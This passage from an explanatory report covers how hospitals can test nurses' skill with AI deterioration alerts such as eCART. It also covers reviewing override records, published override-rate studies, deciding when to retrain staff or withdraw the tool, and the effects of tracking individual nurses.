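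The totals also depend on the mix of cases. At the same rates, a test with 16 right predictions and four wrong ones would give A 17 marks and B about 14.5. With ten of each, B would come out slightly ahead. A single pass mark, such as 15 out of 20, therefore means little unless the mix is known. Separate pass marks are better, perhaps ten of the 12 and six of the eight. These figures are judgements, so a hospital should try them on its own experienced nurses first.

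The eight wrong cases should include low scores for patients who are visibly getting worse as well as mistaken alerts, because nurse A might catch both faulty alerts and none of the missed deteriorations. A mistaken alert belongs in the test only if the nurse could find the mistake, such as another patient's blood pressure in the chart. If the data are sound and the patient simply doesn't deteriorate, the nurse was right to check on her and shouldn't lose a mark for it.

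Eight cases are also too few to rank people. The 95% confidence interval for A's true rate of rejecting wrong advice runs from about 3% to 65%, and B's from about 24% to 91%, so the two nurses could be equally good at it. The separate scores can guide what each nurse practises next. The trainer can judge the course by combining results for the whole ward, since 40 nurses would give 320 answers on wrong advice.

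### How much ten correct answers prove

A nurse who gets ten out of ten has done well, but the result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 69%. That is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which comes from asking how low the rate p could be if ten correct answers in a row had a 2.5% chance:

p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

A nurse who is right 80% of the time would get a perfect score on a ten-question test about once in nine attempts. Wards don't have time for the longer tests needed to show high accuracy. A nurse would need about 35 correct answers in a row to raise the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for her accuracy to 90%, and 72 to raise it to 95%.

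Critical errors therefore need their own rule, under which one is enough to fail. A nurse who makes such an error in 30% of cases has a 97% chance of making it at least once in ten cases, while a nurse who makes it in 1% of cases has about a 10% chance. One critical error is good evidence of a problem but not proof, since about four in a class of 40 careful nurses with that 1% rate would fail. The consequences of failing should allow for these false positives.

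### After a failed check

A nurse who fails the test can keep caring for her patients, but a named colleague should go through every alert with her until she passes. The trainer first asks her to explain her reasoning, since she may have misread the case. They then practise the skill she missed, and she takes a new case that tests it. If she fails again, the trainer and her manager should work out with her whether she needs more time, a different way of learning or different duties.

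If a third of the class fails the same case, the trainer should suspect the case or the course before the nurses.

Only someone who has passed the check should run it. CMS similarly restricts assessment to people with set qualifications. Each nurse's file should record the date, the software version, the cases seen, the two scores, any critical error, the assessor's name and what happened after a failure. The last item is easy to forget, and LabCE lists missing records of corrective action among the reasons inspectors often cite laboratories.

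### Records for reviewing the tool

The SOP already requires a reason for each override and an automatic record of the time, score and version. A log of overrides alone would still mislead a reviewer, because it leaves out cases where a nurse follows wrong advice. If Adam Hart had given the fluids, the log would have shown only that staff acted on the alert.

The reviewer needs records of four groups of patients: those whose alerts nurses overrode, those whose alerts nurses acted on, those who deteriorated without an alert, and those for whom someone called for help without an alert. The reviewer also needs the dates of software updates, threshold changes and outages, and a way to group repeat alerts for the same patient.

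The label "override" can also be misleading, because a doctor who overrides an alert may still plan to act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of its 1,243 alerts, or 59.6%. In 283 of those overrides the doctor chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", in 188 "will review chart" and in 179 "will discuss with patient". Nearly nine in ten overrides recorded a plan to check something or talk to the patient. The entries don't show whether the doctors then did it, so a reviewer has to look for the second reading in the chart.

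### Reading 400 alerts

In this invented example, nurses on a ward received 400 alerts and overrode 30% of them. "Deteriorated" means death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse overrode the alert | 6 (5.0%) | 114 | 120 |
| Nurse acted on the alert | 32 (11.4%) | 248 | 280 |
| Total | 38 (9.5%) | 362 | 400 |

Patients for whom nurses overrode the tool deteriorated less than half as often as the others, but a manager can't safely take this as good news. Nor is it safe to conclude that six of the overrides were mistakes.

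Treatment distorts both rows. Some of the 280 patients recovered because a nurse acted, so 11.4% may understate how ill that group was. If prompt care prevented ten deteriorations, the rate without it would have been 15%, and the nurses chose even better than the table suggests. But the alert may have prompted some of the transfers to intensive care. If 12 of the 32 deteriorations were such transfers, excluding them lowers the rate to 7.1%, close to the 5.0% among the overrides. In the first row, nurses will have closed some alerts because the patient was already on antibiotics, which would partly explain any good outcomes among those patients.

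Missing follow-up can also make the rate too low. Suppose ten of the 120 patients went home or to another hospital within the 24 hours, and the ward counted them as not having deteriorated. If three of them deteriorated after leaving but within the 24 hours, the rate rises from 5.0% to 7.5%. If all ten did, which is unlikely, it would be 13%, higher than the rate in the second row.

The numbers are also small. Even if every alert came from a different patient, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the rows would run from about 1 to 12 percentage points. In practice, alerts repeat for the same patient, so all six deteriorations in the first row could be one man whose alert a nurse closed six times in an evening. That would be a single bad decision or misunderstanding, and a much more urgent finding than six unrelated cases.

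A reviewer who knows that a patient died will find warning signs that seemed unimportant at the time. To limit this hindsight bias, two clinicians should read the chart only up to the moment of the override, without knowing the outcome, and judge separately whether the nurse saw the patient, checked the inputs and had a sound reason. The sample should mix good and bad outcomes so that the reviewers cannot guess the outcome from the choice of cases. For this ward, they might read all six overrides that preceded deterioration, 30 of the other 114, and 30 of the alerts that nurses acted on. At ten minutes a chart, that would take each reviewer 11 hours.

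Suppose the reviewers find that in five of the six cases the nurse had examined the patient and had a good reason for overriding the alert. In the sample of 30 with good outcomes, they find nine alerts that nurses closed without going to the bedside, which scales up to about 34 of the 114. Nearly all the careless overrides on this ward would then have done no visible harm, and a hospital that investigated only deaths and transfers would have missed them.

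### Published studies of overrides

Most research on whether overrides are appropriate concerns medication alerts, which warn a prescriber about an allergy, an interaction or a dose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Across the studies, prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

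| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |

Two of the studies show that the override rate alone is a bad measure, because it would have led a manager to retrain the wrong group. Intensive care clinicians overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. Outpatient clinicians overrode fewer of their alerts about kidney function, 78.2%, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. The intensive care clinicians therefore made about ten inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, and the outpatient clinicians made about 55.

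A low override rate is no better as a target. Nurses may rarely override alerts because the alerts are good, but also because they follow whatever appears on the screen, find overriding too much trouble, or are afraid to do it. At eCART's threshold of 93, a low rate is sensible if following an alert means a five-minute check, but alarming if it means giving antibiotics.

The reviewers in these studies usually agreed with each other, with kappa values (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.97. They used written criteria based on guidelines and earlier research, so two pharmacists could look up whether a drug combination was acceptable. No guideline covers when a nurse may leave a patient with an eCART score of 94 to routine care, so a hospital has to write its own criteria. Its reviewers will probably agree less often. Even high agreement shows only that reviewers applied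 the criteria in the same way.

The most common reasons for overrides in the medication studies were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". The first is easy to click and hard to disprove without reading the chart. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and Poly and colleagues report more adverse drug events with inappropriate overrides in all five.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is the most useful of these papers for anyone considering judging staff by their override rates. It covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, of which prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides from each. Of these 496 overrides, 68.2% were appropriate, so even the most frequent overriders were usually right. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart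 damage, or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

These findings don't establish a normal rate for nurses responding to deterioration scores, because the clinicians, alerts and decisions all differ. The method transfers better. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) assessed the alert and the doctor's response separately, and a ward review should do the same. A poor response to a sound alert suggests a problem with training or staffing. If a nurse correctly overrides an unsound alert, she deserves credit and the software needs checking. Recording only "appropriate override" in that case would leave the software fault uncorrected.

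### Retrain, adjust or withdraw

The pattern across many cases indicates what to change.

| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A few nurses close alerts without new observations, though colleagues on the same shifts don't | Skill or confidence | Coaching and a new competence check |
| Responses are late only at night | Too few staff for the time limit | Change the staffing or the limit |
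| Many nurses make the same error on the same form | Screen design | Redesign the form, then brief the staff |
| Most overrides are for conditions already under treatment | Alerts come late or repeat too soon | Change the muting rule or the recipient |
| Many false alerts and few true ones just above the threshold | Threshold too low for this ward | Test a higher one on past data |
| Patients deteriorate with scores just below the threshold | Threshold too high for this ward | Test a lower one on past data |
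| Error rates jump after an update | Software or data fault | Switch off the alerts until the vendor explains |
| True alerts rarely come before staff have noticed, at any workable threshold | Tool adds little | Withdraw it |

Hospitals will be tempted to use training for faults it can't fix, because it is the easiest remedy to order. At Mott Children's Hospital, sepsis alerts in the children's intensive care unit went off more than twice as often as the team wanted. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* traces some of the repeat alerts to nurses who had not completed a second screening form in the way the software required, which left the first alert active. A reminder might help, but when trained nurses keep filling in a form wrongly, it is probably better to change the form.

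Sometimes an alert is badly designed, and more teaching won't make it useful. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted nurses to arrange a consultation for patients with suicidal thoughts. It responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list rather than to the reason for admission, so an old diagnosis could set it off for someone admitted with a broken hip. It also had no button for the action it recommended.

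Changing a threshold on one month's figures is a mistake. If 38 of 400 alerts are true in one month and 28 of 400 in the next, the PPV has fallen from 9.5% to 7.0%, but chance alone could explain that, since the 95% confidence interval for the change includes zero. But a sudden fall to 2% after an update needs action the same day.

Before the launch, the hospital should write down what would make it withdraw the tool. Otherwise, after a year of training and licence fees, it will always find a reason to wait for another quarter's data. For example, it might keep the tool only if staff had not already recognised the problem in at least a third of true alerts. That threshold is arbitrary, but agreeing on one in advance is better than having none. The hospital should withdraw the tool at once if the vendor can't explain a safety problem. Nurses need clear notice when the tool is withdrawn, because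 some will have come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

### Indicators from NAIL-G

Hospital boards want a few figures they can follow over time. Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues (2026), in *NAIL-G*, propose some as part of a framework for nurses' AI literacy and its governance. Several could apply to a prediction tool:

- the percentage of AI recommendations that staff verify against guidelines and patient data, with a record of the check
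- the number of AI-related incidents and near misses that staff report each quarter, and the time taken to deal with them
- the share of evaluations that report performance by age, sex, language or other characteristics of patients
- the number of concerns about bias that staff raise and the hospital addresses.

The first measure comes closest to showing whether nurses do the bedside check. It needs a strict definition, because a nurse can tick a box labelled "verified" without doing the check. Observations timestamped after the alert are better evidence.

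A rise in near-miss reports from four to 12 may mean that the software has become more dangerous, or that nurses have started to trust the reporting system. The time taken to deal with each report is more informative than the number of reports. Nurses who see that their reports lead to a repair are more likely to send another.

The third indicator could show that the tool works badly for some patients, but the counts from one ward will be very small. If 38 of 400 alerts are true and a tenth of the patients need an interpreter, the PPV for that group may depend on about four true alerts.

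Ibrahim and colleagues say the framework is conceptual and nobody has yet tested it in an educational programme or a practice setting. They built it from 14 existing frameworks and guidance documents, which a single author screened and selected. Many of the other indicators concern student assignments and manuscripts. A hospital can use the relevant ones, but it can't assume that better results on them mean safer patients.

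### Tracking individual nurses

A ward's overall override rate can hide a nurse who dismisses alerts without checking the patient. Suppose 20 nurses receive 20 alerts each, and 19 of them override 30% after a proper check. The other nurse overrides all 20 without leaving the nurses' station. The ward's override rate is then 33.5% instead of 30%, too small a rise for a reviewer to notice. Reviewers would see the problem within a month in individual records, which can also protect a careful nurse whose patient deteriorated after a reasonable override.

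An individual nurse's override rate is unreliable, however. A nurse whose true rate is 30% will override anywhere from two to ten of 20 alerts by chance, so her monthly rate could be 10% or 50% with no change in her practice. Rates also vary with the seniority of the staff and the severity of their patients' illnesses. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. The rate was 64% for residents and 56% for senior faculty, and it ranged from 57% for the most severely ill patients to 69% for the least ill. Ranking nurses by override rate would therefore penalise those with the mildest cases.

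Tracking may also change what nurses do and report. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts, and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. Just over half said managers used AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

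With 202 respondents, each of these percentages could be off by about seven points through chance alone, even if the firm had picked nurses at random. Black Book Research's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* describes the firm as a commercial market research company, and the survey was not an academic study. It asked about AI in general, including staffing software and automatic note-taking, and only 66% of the nurses used predictive risk alerts.

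TechTarget attributes the workarounds and the reluctance to report to the way managers use these data, but a survey at one point in time can't establish that. Black Book Research's press release *Clinicians Have Become Healthcare's Human Middleware* (2026) describes a larger survey in which 80.7% of 1,919 clinicians used at least one workaround every day, for ordinary reasons such as records that don't connect.

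Even if the true figures are somewhat lower, they matter for any review of overrides. If nurses don't feel safe overriding, a low override rate partly reflects fear, and if they don't report near misses, the hospital loses its best source of information about the tool's faults. It is more worrying for a tool like eCART that 52 percent of the nurses had changed when they charted or the order of their care to avoid negative flags. Charting to avoid flags may also give the software false or late data.

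The case for some individual tracking still seems strong, because closing alerts without seeing patients is dangerous and ward figures won't reveal it. But the hospital should track only that behaviour, not individual nurses' override rates. The software can list alerts that a nurse closed with no new observations in the following hour, while ordinary reviews use ward totals without names. A peer trainer outside the nurse's line of management should read the list, and the results should stay out of the nurse's appraisal unless the trainer finds a repeated pattern that coaching hasn't changed. The hospital should explain all this to staff before the first alert.

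Such a list will include alerts that nurses had good reason to close. A nurse may have closed one while the patient was in the scanner, or while a colleague examined the patient and charted the readings late. The reviewer should ask the nurse what happened before drawing any conclusion.
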